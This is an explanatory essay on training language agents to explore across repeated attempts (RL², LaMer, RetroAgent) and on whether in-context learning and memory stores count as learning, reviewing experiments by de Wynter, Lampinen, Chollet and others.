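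| Plan | Attempt one | Attempt two | Attempt three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always press the safe button | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.80 |
| Test the new button in attempt one | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1.92 |
| Test it in attempt two | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 1.76 |
| Test it in attempt three | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.60 |

Single-attempt training favours the safe button when the new one is untested, because 0.6 is more than 0.4. It could still teach the model to press the new button when the record shows that it gave a reward of 1, but a model trained this way would never create such a record. Training on the undiscounted total favours testing the new button in the first attempt but not later, when too few attempts remain to make up for the expected loss.

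With a discount $\gamma$ across attempts, testing first changes the total by

$$-0.2+0.16\,(\gamma+\gamma^2)$$

which is positive only when $\gamma$ is above about 0.72. At 0.6, the default in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, chain training would also favour the safe button in this example. As in the two-session example, the discount determines how large a sacrifice is worthwhile.

The scoring rule also affects whether training favours exploration. *MAGE* (2026), another method for language agents, scores each attempt by how much it improves on the one before. The first attempt's reward therefore adds to its own score but is subtracted, after discounting, from the second attempt's score. With a discount of 0.6, the first attempt's reward has a net weight of 0.4, and the two later attempts share a weight of 0.6. Testing first is worth 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.616, compared with 0.6 for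 always pressing the safe button, so this rule favours the test at the same discount. With no discount, the first attempt's reward would cancel out, and training would not directly reward the model for doing well on it.

Training may not find the better plan even when that plan has a higher total reward. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) reports that existing methods get stuck not exploring when exploration lowers reward in early attempts. The bandit shows one way this can happen. Suppose that after a successful test the model acts on the result only a fraction $q$ of the time and otherwise returns to the safe button. Testing first then changes the undiscounted total by $-0.2+0.32q$, which is negative when $q$ is below 0.625. A model that has not yet learned to use its record therefore gets less reward if it explores, and training may stop it from testing before it learns to use the results.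 *First-Explore* avoids this problem by training one policy only to explore and another only to exploit.

### Recurrent networks that learned to learn

The approach dates from two papers of November 2016. Both used recurrent neural networks, and the internal state these networks carry from one step to the next served as the record. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) kept the state across the attempts of a chain and cleared it between chains. Each chain had a newly drawn task, so the network could not store the answer in its weights. Its inputs included its last action, its last reward and a flag that marked the end of each attempt. A standard algorithm trained it to maximize the chain's total discounted reward.

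On bandit problems with ten buttons and 100 presses, the trained network earned 83.5 on average. The Gittins index, a calculation that gives ideal play in a closely related problem, earned 82.8, a greedy player 77.1 and a random one 49.9. With 50 buttons and 500 presses, the network earned 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to copy the index's play, it matched the index, so the network could represent a better procedure than the one it had learned from reward.

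In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 20,000 bandits with two buttons and 100 presses each. They gave it the number of the current press, so it could learn when exploration stops being worthwhile. They then froze its weights and tested it on 300 new bandits. It lost less reward through poor choices than UCB, the standard algorithm in the earlier button game, but more than the Gittins index. When they removed the reward from its input, it did no better than chance.

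A model can acquire similar behaviour without anyone rewarding it for later attempts. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms on many separate tasks and saved their whole learning histories, from clumsy early attempts to skilled late ones. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next action in these histories:

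$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)}\mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\,o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

Here $h_{t-1}^{(n)}$ is the history of task $n$ so far, and $o_t^{(n)}$ is the current observation. The actions improve over each history, so a model whose context spans several attempts has to continue the improvement to predict them well. With its weights frozen, the transformer explored new tasks and improved on them, using less experience than the algorithms it had copied. A version trained only on expert play did poorly on the bandit test.

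The transformer explores early because the algorithms in its training data did. No reward from a later attempt affected its weights, so a model that explores first and exploits later was not necessarily rewarded for doing so in training.

### Language agents with three attempts

Jiang and colleagues' ICLR 2026 paper applies chain training to language models. Their framework, LaMer, gives the agent up to three attempts from the same starting state. After a failure, the agent writes a reflection, much as in Reflexion, and the next attempt has the earlier attempts and reflections in its context. The chain ends at the first success, which earns a reward of 10. Training credits each reflection with the reward that follows it, so the agent learns to write reflections as well as to act on them.

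The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in four text environments. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can get them permanently stuck. In MineSweeper, it opens cells on a grid with hidden mines. Webshop is the simulated shop where Reflexion failed, and in ALFWorld the agent does household tasks. The strongest baseline was GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that assigns credit more finely within an attempt. In each update, GiGPO used 24 separate attempts per task and LaMer used eight chains of up to three attempts, so both had a budget of 24 attempts per task.

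The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. The baseline normally retries without seeing its earlier attempts, but the fourth column shows its results when the researchers gave it the record at test time.

| Environment | GiGPO, first attempt | GiGPO, within three | GiGPO, within three, with the record | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 47.9 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
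| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 60.4 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 74.0 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

(The paper's abstract switches the gains for MineSweeper and Webshop, which are 19 and 14 points.)

The baseline gained little from retrying because it tended to repeat itself. If its failures on Webshop had been independent from one attempt to the next, three attempts would have solved $1-0.266^3$, or 98%, of the tasks. Jiang and colleagues also found that the untrained model's attempts varied most and the baseline's least, with LaMer's in between.

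Reflection did not help the small Qwen3-4B model before training. It solved 12.1% of Sokoban puzzles within three attempts with Reflexion and 12.9% without it. After chain training, LaMer solved 56.4% of the puzzles when the context carried only reflections and 34.8% when it carried only past attempts. In contrast, Song and colleagues found that frozen models did better with raw attempts and rewards than with reflections. LaMer's training had rewarded reflections for helping the next attempt.

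The best discount depended on the environment. About 0.6 worked best for Sokoban and Webshop, while MineSweeper, where a failed attempt can reveal where a mine is, did better at 0.9. The settings ran from 0.3 to 0.9, with no run at 0, which would have kept the record in the context but credited each attempt only with its own reward. Without that run, the experiment cannot separate the effect of crediting attempts for later rewards from the effect of practising with a record.

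The trained behaviour carried over to new tasks in familiar environments, which is a modest kind of transfer. In ALFWorld, the agents trained on four kinds of household task and then faced two new kinds. LaMer solved 81.0% of the tasks that involve cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning, and 50.2% of the tasks that involve moving two objects, compared with 36.0%. It also kept a lead of about 10 points in Sokoban and 5 in MineSweeper on the hardest boards, which had more boxes or mines than any in training.

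### Did the agents give up the first attempt?

On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer solved fewer tasks than GiGPO on the first attempt but more within three, a pattern that chain training rewards. LaMer's training counted a success as 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third. Applying these weights to the test results, and ignoring the discount within attempts, gives LaMer a higher score than GiGPO on both MineSweeper (0.60 against 0.54) and Webshop (0.79 against 0.74).

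The drop could have another cause. LaMer practised each task from a blank record eight times per update and the baseline 24 times, so LaMer may have been less skilled at first attempts. Other results don't settle the question. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, LaMer was ahead from the first attempt, with 47.7% on MineSweeper compared with 39.1% for GiGPO. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), who developed a competing method, reran LaMer on Qwen2.5-7B in *RetroAgent*. It solved 33.3% of MineSweeper boards on the first attempt, compared with 39.3% for ordinary GRPO, but was ahead of GRPO on Sokoban and ALFWorld.

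A cleaner test would examine what the agent does in the first attempt. An agent gathering information should open cells that reveal more about the board even when a safer cell is available, and it should stop doing so when told it has only one attempt.

### What RetroAgent optimises

Zhang and colleagues describe RetroAgent as a way to train agents that evolve across attempts. Its objective is narrower than that. After each attempt, the model writes a reflection $z$ with three parts: a score $\phi$ between 0 and 1 for how much of the task it completed, a prediction $c$ of whether the attempt succeeded, and a lesson in words. Training maximises

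$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(R^{\text{ext}}+R^{\text{int}}\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[R^{\text{reflect}}\big]$$

$R^{\text{ext}}$ is the ordinary task reward for the attempt. $R^{\text{int}}$ is a bonus for progress:

$$R^{\text{int}}=\max(0,\ \phi-\Phi_x)$$

Here $\Phi_x$ is the best average success rate that any earlier group of attempts reached on task $x$. The rule uses it to distinguish promising failures from useless ones. If the best earlier group succeeded on two attempts out of eight, $\Phi_x$ is 0.25, and a failed attempt with a reflection score of 0.6 earns a bonus of 0.35. Once a group has succeeded on six out of eight, $\Phi_x$ is 0.75 and the same attempt earns no bonus.

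The last term, $R^{\text{reflect}}$, equals the task reward if the model's prediction of success or failure was right, and 0 otherwise. Training applies it to every word of the reflection, including the lesson. A lesson therefore gets reinforced when the prediction beside it is correct, whether or not the lesson helps any later attempt. (In a second version of RetroAgent, $\lambda$ is 0 and the model writes reflections without any training in writing them.)

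In RetroAgent, later results affect which lessons the software retrieves. Each lesson has a usefulness score that rises when attempts that read it succeed and falls when they fail. The software combines this score with the lesson's similarity to the current task and a bonus for lessons it has rarely tried. The lessons carry information forward, but no later reward goes back to the attempt or the reflection that produced them. The bonus in an attempt's own reward compares it only with past attempts. RetroAgent therefore trains the model to maximize reward within a single attempt, while LaMer trains it to maximize reward across the whole chain of attempts.

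RetroAgent still did well. On Qwen2.5-7B, it solved 82.3% of Webshop tasks on the first attempt, compared with 66.9% for GRPO, and 38.3% of Sokoban puzzles, compared with 11.2%. Without the lessons at test time, its Webshop score fell only to 77.1%, so most of the gain over GRPO was in the weights. RetroAgent explores more during training to end up with a better policy, whereas LaMer trains the model to explore during use.

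The RetroAgent experiments also show that training on linked attempts is not always necessary. Their GRPO baseline, trained on single attempts, solved 66.9% of Webshop tasks on one attempt, 87.8% within two and 97.1% within three, close to what we would expect if each attempt failed independently. RetroAgent reached 99.0% within three. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, GRPO stayed at 73% however often it retried. The two groups used different base models, and the benefit of training on linked attempts seems to depend heavily on how repetitive the single-attempt agent has become.

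### Past the end of the trained chain

Chain training selects for giving up reward in one attempt to gain more in the next, so this behaviour can arise without an outer loop, a confused learning algorithm or an accidental goal. This changes how to interpret some tests for looking ahead. If a model trained this way accepts less reward now for more in the next attempt, it may only be doing what its training rewarded, and the result doesn't show whether it cares about anything after the chain ends.

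The incentivized episode ends with the chain's last attempt. In the bandit, the model learns to test in attempt one and never in attempt three. Nothing the model does in one chain can affect the next, because each chain starts with an empty record and usually a different task. As with Carlsmith's gold coins, training penalises an aim that extends past the chain only if that aim reduces reward within the chain.

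The closest evidence on longer chains of attempts comes from Duan and colleagues. They trained an agent to find a hidden target in small mazes, with two attempts at each maze, and then tested it with five. Its successful routes averaged 52.4 steps on the first attempt, 39.1 on the second, and 42.6, 43.5 and 43.9 on the next three. It found the target more than 99% of the time on every attempt. In mazes larger than those it had trained on, its routes were also shortest on the second attempt, and later routes remained shorter than the first.

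The agent therefore kept using what it had learned for three attempts beyond the longest chain in its training, but it did not improve further. This is evidence that the agent can use a record, but not that it will give up reward now to explore, because an agent that already knows where the target is has little reason to explore. The transfer tests for LaMer changed the tasks but kept the limit of three attempts, so they do not show what happens after the third.

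The bandit allows a more direct test. A researcher could train a model on chains of three attempts, then tell it that it has six and introduce a second unknown button at attempt three. Testing that button would lower the reward by 0.2 on that attempt and raise it by 0.16 on each of the three remaining attempts, a net gain of 0.28. The model would press the button if it had learned to test whenever enough attempts remain, but ignore it if it had learned never to test on the third attempt.

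Pressing the button would show only that the model can plan over a longer chain when told about it. To test whether it also plans for a chain it has not been told about, the researcher could end the task at attempt three and add the note-writing test proposed earlier for memory stores, with a file that only the next chain can read. An agent with a memory store can face this situation in ordinary use, because its files remain after the last session its training would have counted.

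## Does learning from the context count as learning?

A frozen model can beat its first score when its context holds a record of earlier attempts, as the Game of 24 results showed. Researchers disagree about whether this is learning, partly because they use the word to mean different things.

### Four criteria

By the strictest criterion, a language model learns only when its weights change. Sewon Min, who has studied how models use examples, took this view in an interview for The Gradient's review of early research, *In-Context Learning, In Context*. If learning means gaining a new ability, she said, then "learning has to be with gradient updates". On this view, whatever a model does at test time is a consequence of what it learned in pretraining.

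Psychologists and education researchers broadly agree that learning is the ability to behave in a certain way as a result of experience, according to *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025). Computer scientists tend to require generalisation as well, so a learner must do well on cases it has not seen. Some psychological theories also require retention, meaning that the learner can still use what it learned later on.

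The table applies these criteria to a retained transcript, a note that a model rereads, and few-shot prompting, in which a person puts a few solved examples into the context before asking the question.

| Criterion | Few-shot prompting | Retained transcript | Reread note |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parameters change | No | No | No |
| Experience improves performance | Yes, if the examples help, though a person usually chose them | Yes, if the record includes reliable scores | Yes, if the note is accurate and relevant |
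| The improvement extends to new cases | Sometimes | Sometimes, but a retry of the same problem doesn't show it | Only if the note says something true beyond the case it came from |
| The improvement outlasts the context | No | Yes, while the software keeps reloading the transcript | Yes, while the store keeps the note and retrieval finds it |

Anyone who shares Min's view can stop at the first row. But the line between context and weights is less sharp than it looks, because an effect of the context can be rewritten as a change of weights. Suppose one layer of a network multiplies its input by a grid of weights $W$. Without the context the input is $a$, and with the context it is $a + d$. Then

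$$W(a+d) = \Big(W + \frac{W d\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\Big)\,a$$

so the frozen layer produces exactly what a layer with altered weights would have produced without the context. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, analyse in-context learning in terms of implicit dynamics inside a frozen model. The rewriting doesn't refute Min. The altered weights would be different for each input $a$, and nothing is left of them once the software clears the context.

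### Does it meet the formal definition?

De Wynter argues that in-context learning fits the standard definition in computer science, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. A learner $f$ sees examples $x$ with their correct labels $c(x)$. Its error on a set of new cases $E$ is the share it gets wrong:

$$\text{error}(f,E)=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x\in E}\mathbf{1}[f(x)\neq c(x)]$$

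It has learned the task if this error is probably small:

$$\Pr\big[\text{error}(f,E)\le\epsilon\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the learner must get at most 10% of new cases wrong for at least 95% of randomly drawn sets of examples.

The definition does not limit how the learner uses its examples, so a model can learn without any change to its weights. De Wynter therefore counts the frozen model and its prompt together as the learner, the solved examples as training data, and the question as a new case. This shows only that the definition can apply to in-context learning. Whether a particular model learns a particular task depends on its error, which has to be measured by experiment.

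De Wynter also requires the error to stay low when the new cases come from a different distribution than the examples. This is stricter than Valiant's framework, although de Wynter presents it as a restatement that leaves the framework unchanged. In the usual definition, the new cases come from the same distribution as the examples, so a model can pass Valiant's test and fail de Wynter's.

### Nine tasks and 1.89 million predictions

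De Wynter's experiment, published at ICLR in 2026, used artificial symbols so that models had to work from the examples instead of general knowledge. Eight of the nine tasks are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of zeros, or whether a path through a graph visits every point once. In the ninth, the model calculates the balance left in a vending machine. De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE with up to 100 examples and several prompt styles, collecting 1.89 million predictions from each model.

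The table gives accuracy in percent. The average is for the best combination of prompt style and number of examples. The last column gives the best result from three conventional methods (a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour method and a small neural network), which de Wynter ran on five of the tasks.

| Task | Average across models | Best single model | Best conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
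| Find a fixed pattern in a string | 94 | 96 | 87 |
| Check a path through a graph | 89 | 93 | – |
| Check a vending machine balance | 81 | 94 | 84 |
| Even number of zeros | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| Complete a maze path | 77 | 83 | – |
| Check a series of stack operations | 73 | 92 | 72 |
| Check a maze solution | 63 | 70 | – |
| Check a reversed string | 61 | 77 | 72 |
| Calculate a vending machine balance | 16 | 20 | – |

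(Some averages leave out a model that ran out of room for its output.)

Because de Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the cases, a model that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 95%. The models nearly reached that on pattern finding. Guessing gets about 50% on the yes-or-no tasks, so 61% on reversed strings is poor. On the vending machine calculation, extra examples made almost no difference. Results also varied between tasks of similar difficulty: average scores on pattern finding and checking a maze solution were 31 points apart, though both need only the simplest kind of machine in formal language theory.

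More examples generally helped, and in seven of the nine tasks the best average came with 50 or 100 examples. Accuracy fell as the test cases became less like the examples. In the pattern task, for instance, the average string grew from 40 characters to 179. The fall was steepest with chain-of-thought prompts, in which the model writes out its steps, although those prompts had also given the best results in four of the tasks.

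When de Wynter replaced the task description with random words, accuracy started low but roughly caught up as the number of examples grew. When the worked steps were random words too, accuracy averaged 23%, although GPT-4o still reached 63% on counting zeros with 100 examples. This suggests that the models relied more on patterns in the examples than on the instructions. However, GPT-4o's average accuracy was at least as high when every example had the answer "no". A learner that works out a rule by comparing positive and negative cases should have struggled, so some of the knowledge must have come from elsewhere in the prompt or from pretraining.

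De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is formally a kind of learning but not a robust one. The study's design makes the language models look worse than they were, because they had at most 100 examples while the conventional methods had 2,000, and because De Wynter counted answers in the wrong format as wrong. With two examples and no description, average accuracy on several yes-or-no tasks was between 9% and 22%, far below guessing, so part of the later improvement came from learning to format answers.

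The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the experiment left out reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought by default. De Wynter expects reasoning models to do better but to remain brittle when the test cases change. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a rerun with current models.

### A much broader definition

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, set a lower bar. They count a task as involving in-context learning if earlier observations make better predictions possible:

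$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi^*(o_1,\dots,o_t))\big] \;<\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi^*(o_t,t))\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the penalty for bad predictions. The policy on the left is the best possible one that sees everything up to step $t$. The policy on the right is the best one that sees only the present observation and the step number. Including the step number excludes tasks such as always reciting the same sequence, which depend on the step number but not on information from the context.

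Even very simple tasks count as learning from the context. Suppose a model is given a random digit and must repeat it ten steps later. Without the context it can only guess, and the usual logarithmic penalty is $-\ln 0.1$, or 2.3. With the context the penalty can be zero. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a model trained on a similar task with lists of numbers can store and repeat lists that never appeared in its training. They also count ordinary language comprehension as learning from the context. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", a reader needs the rest of the sentence to work out that "it" means the trophy.

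On one account, the ability to solve tasks from examples grows out of simpler abilities. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested part of this idea in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*. Pretraining text often contains pairs of phrases built on the same template, such as "Alex has a pet snake" and "Blake has a pet hamster". Removing such pairs from the training data reduced the models' in-context accuracy by 51%, compared with 2% for removing random material. Pretraining therefore seems to teach models a general tendency to follow repeated patterns.

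Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that a definition this broad may seem to make the word "learning" empty. They respond with a case they expect most readers to accept as learning, in which a model reads the definition of a new word and then uses the word correctly. If that is learning, then using a sentence to work out what "it" refers to differs only in degree. They add that meeting the definition doesn't guarantee a useful kind of generalisation. A model may learn a function from whole numbers and fail to apply it to fractions, or learn a rule from examples but not from an explanation of it.

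Under this definition, any note in a memory store that makes better predictions possible in a later session counts as learning, even a saved phone number. The definition therefore separates useful notes from useless ones, but it does not settle whether the model has acquired anything beyond the text in front of it, which is where sceptics disagree with everyone else.

### Inference over known tasks

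One account of the mechanism is Bayesian inference, in which a model starts with beliefs about which task it faces and revises them with each example. The Gradient's review describes a model of this by Xie and colleagues. Every pretraining document comes from a hidden "concept", such as a topic and style, and to predict the text well a model must infer the concept as it reads. It then treats a prompt as another document. With $\theta$ for the concept, its prediction is

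$$P(y\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{\theta}P(y\mid\text{prompt},\theta)\,P(\theta\mid\text{prompt})$$

Suppose a prompt begins "3 → 9". The rule could be to triple the number or to square it. If the model gives tripling a probability of 0.7, it will predict 15 for the number 5 with probability 0.7 and 25 with probability 0.3. If the prompt then adds "4 → 16", only squaring fits both examples, and the model predicts 25. The model could already square numbers, so the examples only determined which of its skills it used.

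Xie and colleagues proved that a model can learn in context when its training documents come from a mixture of simple statistical processes. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) reaches a similar result with PAC-style guarantees, assuming that pretraining text is a mixture of the tasks that people later put in prompts. Both results depend on idealised training data. The Gradient reports an objection from Gabriel Poesia that applies even if one accepts the idealisation. A perfect Bayesian predictor would learn in context, but a model that predicts equally well doesn't necessarily work like one.

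Later theory separates choosing the right task from performing it well. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that pretraining data with more rare and extreme cases help a model choose the right task, especially an unfamiliar one, but make it generalise worse when training data are limited.

### Gradient descent inside the network

A second account is that the network runs a learning algorithm while it reads. The simplest version is linear regression, in which the model must find the number $w$ in the rule $y = wx$ from examples $(x_i, y_i)$. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$, starting from $w=0$, gives

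$$w=\eta\sum_i y_i x_i \qquad\text{so the prediction for a new } x \text{ is}\qquad \eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i x)$$

The prediction is a sum of the earlier answers, each weighted according to how its input compares with the new one. A transformer's attention can compute such sums. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and $\eta = 0.2$, the prediction for $x = 3$ is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is correct. The value $w = 2$ exists only as a temporary result inside the network.

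According to The Gradient, Akyürek and colleagues found that small transformers trained on regression problems behaved like known algorithms. One-layer models came close to a single step of gradient descent, and larger ones matched exact regression methods. But agreement on familiar data can't establish that a network runs the algorithm. Hill, Eyre and Creager dispute the regression result in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, focusing on how such networks generalise outside their training distribution. A small network trained only on regression is also very different from a commercial language model reading a list of customer complaints.

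### Retrieval of what the model already knows

On the retrieval account, examples mainly help the model retrieve what it learned in training. This account is compatible with Bayesian inference, which could be how the model finds the right memory, but it makes a stronger claim about where the answers come from. The best-known evidence is an experiment by Min and colleagues, described in The Gradient. On a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks, examples with random labels helped almost as much as examples with correct ones. The models needed examples that showed the kind of input, the possible answers and the format, but the examples hardly needed to match inputs with the right answers.

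In *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) looked directly for memorised text and found that examples usually surface more memorised training data than a question alone, with unlabelled examples surfacing the most. When examples improved performance, the improvement correlated very strongly with memorisation. This correlation does not establish the cause, since a model may both remember more of a familiar test and be better at it.

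Experiments with deliberately wrong or meaningless labels show the limits of this account. As The Gradient reports, Wei and colleagues reversed every label in the examples, so that praise was labelled "negative". Small models kept using the ordinary meaning of the words, while large models followed the reversed labels. Large models also did much better than small ones when the labels were meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar". The models Monea and colleagues tested also improved when given examples with meaningless labels, and the mapping from those labels to categories cannot have been in the training data.

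Retrieval therefore explains many results but not all, and its share seems to shrink as models grow. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes a cleaner way to measure that share than testing commercial models, whose training data outsiders can't inspect. The method is to train a transformer on only part of a space of possible tasks and then test it on the rest.

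### Chollet's objection

The best-known sceptic is François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Chollet said in 2024 that language models are "basically frozen at inference time" and "not actually learning anything". *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, a sympathetic summary of his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, sets out his reasons. He regards a language model as a very large database that can interpolate between stored items. He thinks such a database could automate many jobs as long as the work stays the same, but the world keeps changing, so nobody can train a system in advance on everything it will need. He defines intelligence as the ability to master new skills quickly from little data.

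Chollet's evidence was that language models at the time did badly on ARC, although the puzzles need very little knowledge, and that they could decode Caesar ciphers only for shifts common in their training data. A Caesar cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a system that had learned the method could decode any shift. Patel replied that Gemini 1.5 could translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Chollet answered that a model with that ability ought to solve ARC puzzles, which are much simpler.

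Soon afterwards, Redwood Research published a method that scored about 50% on ARC with a GPT model. On a part of the easier training set, where people get 85%, it scored 72%. The debate that followed turned on three statements that cannot all be true:

1. Doing well on ARC requires learning on the spot.
2. A system built on a current language model does well on ARC.
3. Current language models never learn while they are running.

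The Redwood researcher rejected the third. A sceptic was inclined to keep it and considered giving up one of the others. Someone with a copy of the answers could score 100% on the puzzles without learning anything, so a high score doesn't prove learning. Alternatively, a model might have memorised many solution templates and select the one that fits.

The sceptic also argued that a frozen model can't learn because nothing in it takes on a new state. The reply was that the hardware doesn't change during ordinary training either. Learning requires something to change, but it need not be the weights. When a model reads a prompt, the change is in the activations, the temporary numbers the network computes from the text. Another part of the reply was that anyone who says only the activations learn should also say that when a person remembers something for less than a minute, only the brain's passing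 electrical state has learned, not the brain.

The reply answers the argument from frozen weights, but not the one about templates. Choosing a template and learning a rule can produce the same answer, so telling them apart takes a task that has no template, such as recalling random pairings. If somebody assigns each of 20 objects one of ten codes at random, there are $10^{20}$ possible lists, so a model that gives the right codes after reading the list got them from the context. A sceptic can call this copying. A harder test is whether the model can apply a new rule to a new case, and there the dispute is about how much a rule can differ from the model's training before the model fails.

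Chollet's position shifted on this point. In December 2024, in a statement that Willison (2024) quoted, he credited OpenAI's o3 with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models". The model had scored 75.7% on a non-public set of ARC puzzles, and 87.5% with far more computing power. Its weights don't change while it answers, so by his assessment a model with frozen weights can adapt to new tasks.

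### When a memory store keeps the result

Of the arguments against counting in-context learning as learning, a memory store most directly answers the one that nothing remains afterwards. De Wynter sets aside theories of learning that require storing knowledge and retrieving it after arbitrary periods, because in-context learning does not do this. An agent with a memory store can meet that requirement by writing down a rule on Monday and applying it on Friday. A sceptic can reply that only the file retained the rule, and this objection holds if the agent is the model alone. But if the agent includes its store, as Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto's mind includes his notebook, then the agent retained the rule.

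If a model needs 100 solved examples to do a task, a store can keep all 100, but the model then has to work out the rule again in every session. A stored note that states the rule saves the model that work, but it also preserves any mistake in the rule. De Wynter's models often did well on cases like their examples and worse on longer ones, so a rule inferred from short strings could mislead the model in all later sessions that involve longer strings.

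Min's objection still holds, because it rests on a definition that no amount of text can satisfy. The template objection holds too. A note saying that a customer's messages use a Caesar cipher with a shift of seven is useful only to a model that can apply that shift. In general, a store can make a frozen model behave only in ways that some text could already have made it behave. That limit doesn't by itself rule out learning, since ordinary training is also confined to what the network's design can represent, but the two ranges differ in size. Measured comparisons, such as Confavreux, Singh and colleagues' *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), bear on how large the difference is.

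A related objection, which is harder to answer, is that weight training can make a model better at learning, while a frozen model in its twentieth session reads and writes notes with the same skill as in its first, unless something in the notes improves how it does so. A fresh copy given the same notes would perform just as well. Lampinen and colleagues cite experiments by Coda-Forno and colleagues that may partly answer this objection. Language models that worked through a series of related tasks in one context learned the later tasks faster than the earlier ones. But the earlier tasks were still in the context, so to keep that gain in a new session, the model would need either the full record or a note that captured what had made it faster.

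## How much of what weight training does can long contexts and stored notes do instead?

How much stored text can help a frozen model depends on how much the model can read at once and how well it uses what it reads. Researchers have measured both, and some have compared the results with those of training the weights on the same material.

### From a few examples to thousands

Early prompts held only a few solved examples because contexts were small. GPT-3's context held about 2,000 tokens in 2020, and GPT-4 Turbo's held 128,000 in 2023. In a standard dataset of bank customers' messages, a message and its label take about 27 tokens, so the number of examples that fit grew from about 70 to more than 4,000. Researchers call the use of hundreds or thousands of examples many-shot in-context learning.

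Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, tested the effect of putting more examples in the prompt on five classification tasks with 6 to 151 categories. With a version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that could read 80,000 tokens, going from 10 examples to 1,000 raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 points. The model seems to gain mainly by looking up relevant examples, because accuracy hardly fell when the researchers let each example attend only to others nearby and let only the question attend to all of them.

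If a long context helps by letting the model look up relevant examples, a good search can replace much of that length. On the bank messages, the original Llama 2, which has room for only 4,000 tokens, reached 93% when software chose examples that shared words with the question, while the 80,000-token version reached 88% with random examples.

Later studies found smaller gains in some newer models. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) measured them on predictions from tables of data, and *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) on mathematics problems with worked solutions.

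| Task | Model | Number of examples | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five sorting tasks | Llama 2 7B, 80,000-token version | 10 to 1,000 | 36.8 points higher |
| Tables of data | Model trained further on such prompts | 8 to 512 | Over 15% higher |
| Tables of data | GPT-5-mini | 8 to 512 | About 4.7% higher |
| Tables of data | o3-mini | 8 to 512 | About 1.8% higher |
| Geometry problems | Qwen3-14B, reasoning mode on | 16 to 128 | From 66.2% to 73.1% |

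The specially trained model gained at least three times as much as GPT-5-mini, so the ability to use many examples comes partly from weight training.

More examples do not help every task. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) separates tasks where a model only has to find similar examples from tasks where it needs all of them. The best models did well on the first kind up to 64,000 tokens, but many dropped sharply on the second at only 16,000. In *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025), increasing the number of examples from 128 to 1,024 helped Qwen2.5-72B on open-ended tasks but slightly hurt it on two tests with fixed answer options.

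The benefit of choosing examples carefully also varies by task. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) concluded from 18 datasets that the main difficulty had shifted from selecting the best examples to collecting enough of them. But on one of the two fixed-option tests, using 128 carefully chosen examples gave a score of 77.3%, compared with 61.6% for randomly chosen ones.

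Chung and colleagues found that adding worked solutions to the prompt often made models without a reasoning mode worse, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Choosing the examples most similar to the question helped with bank messages but lowered accuracy in mathematics, because two problems can look alike and need different methods. The order of the solutions also mattered more as their number grew. Many memory stores search by similarity, so they may be better at supplying facts than methods.

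### The same information in the context and in the weights

A direct comparison gives a model the same facts through weight training and in its context, then asks questions that need more than repetition. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) reports the best-known failure of weight training. After a model was trained on invented facts of the form "A is B", it could not name A when given B, and it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one.

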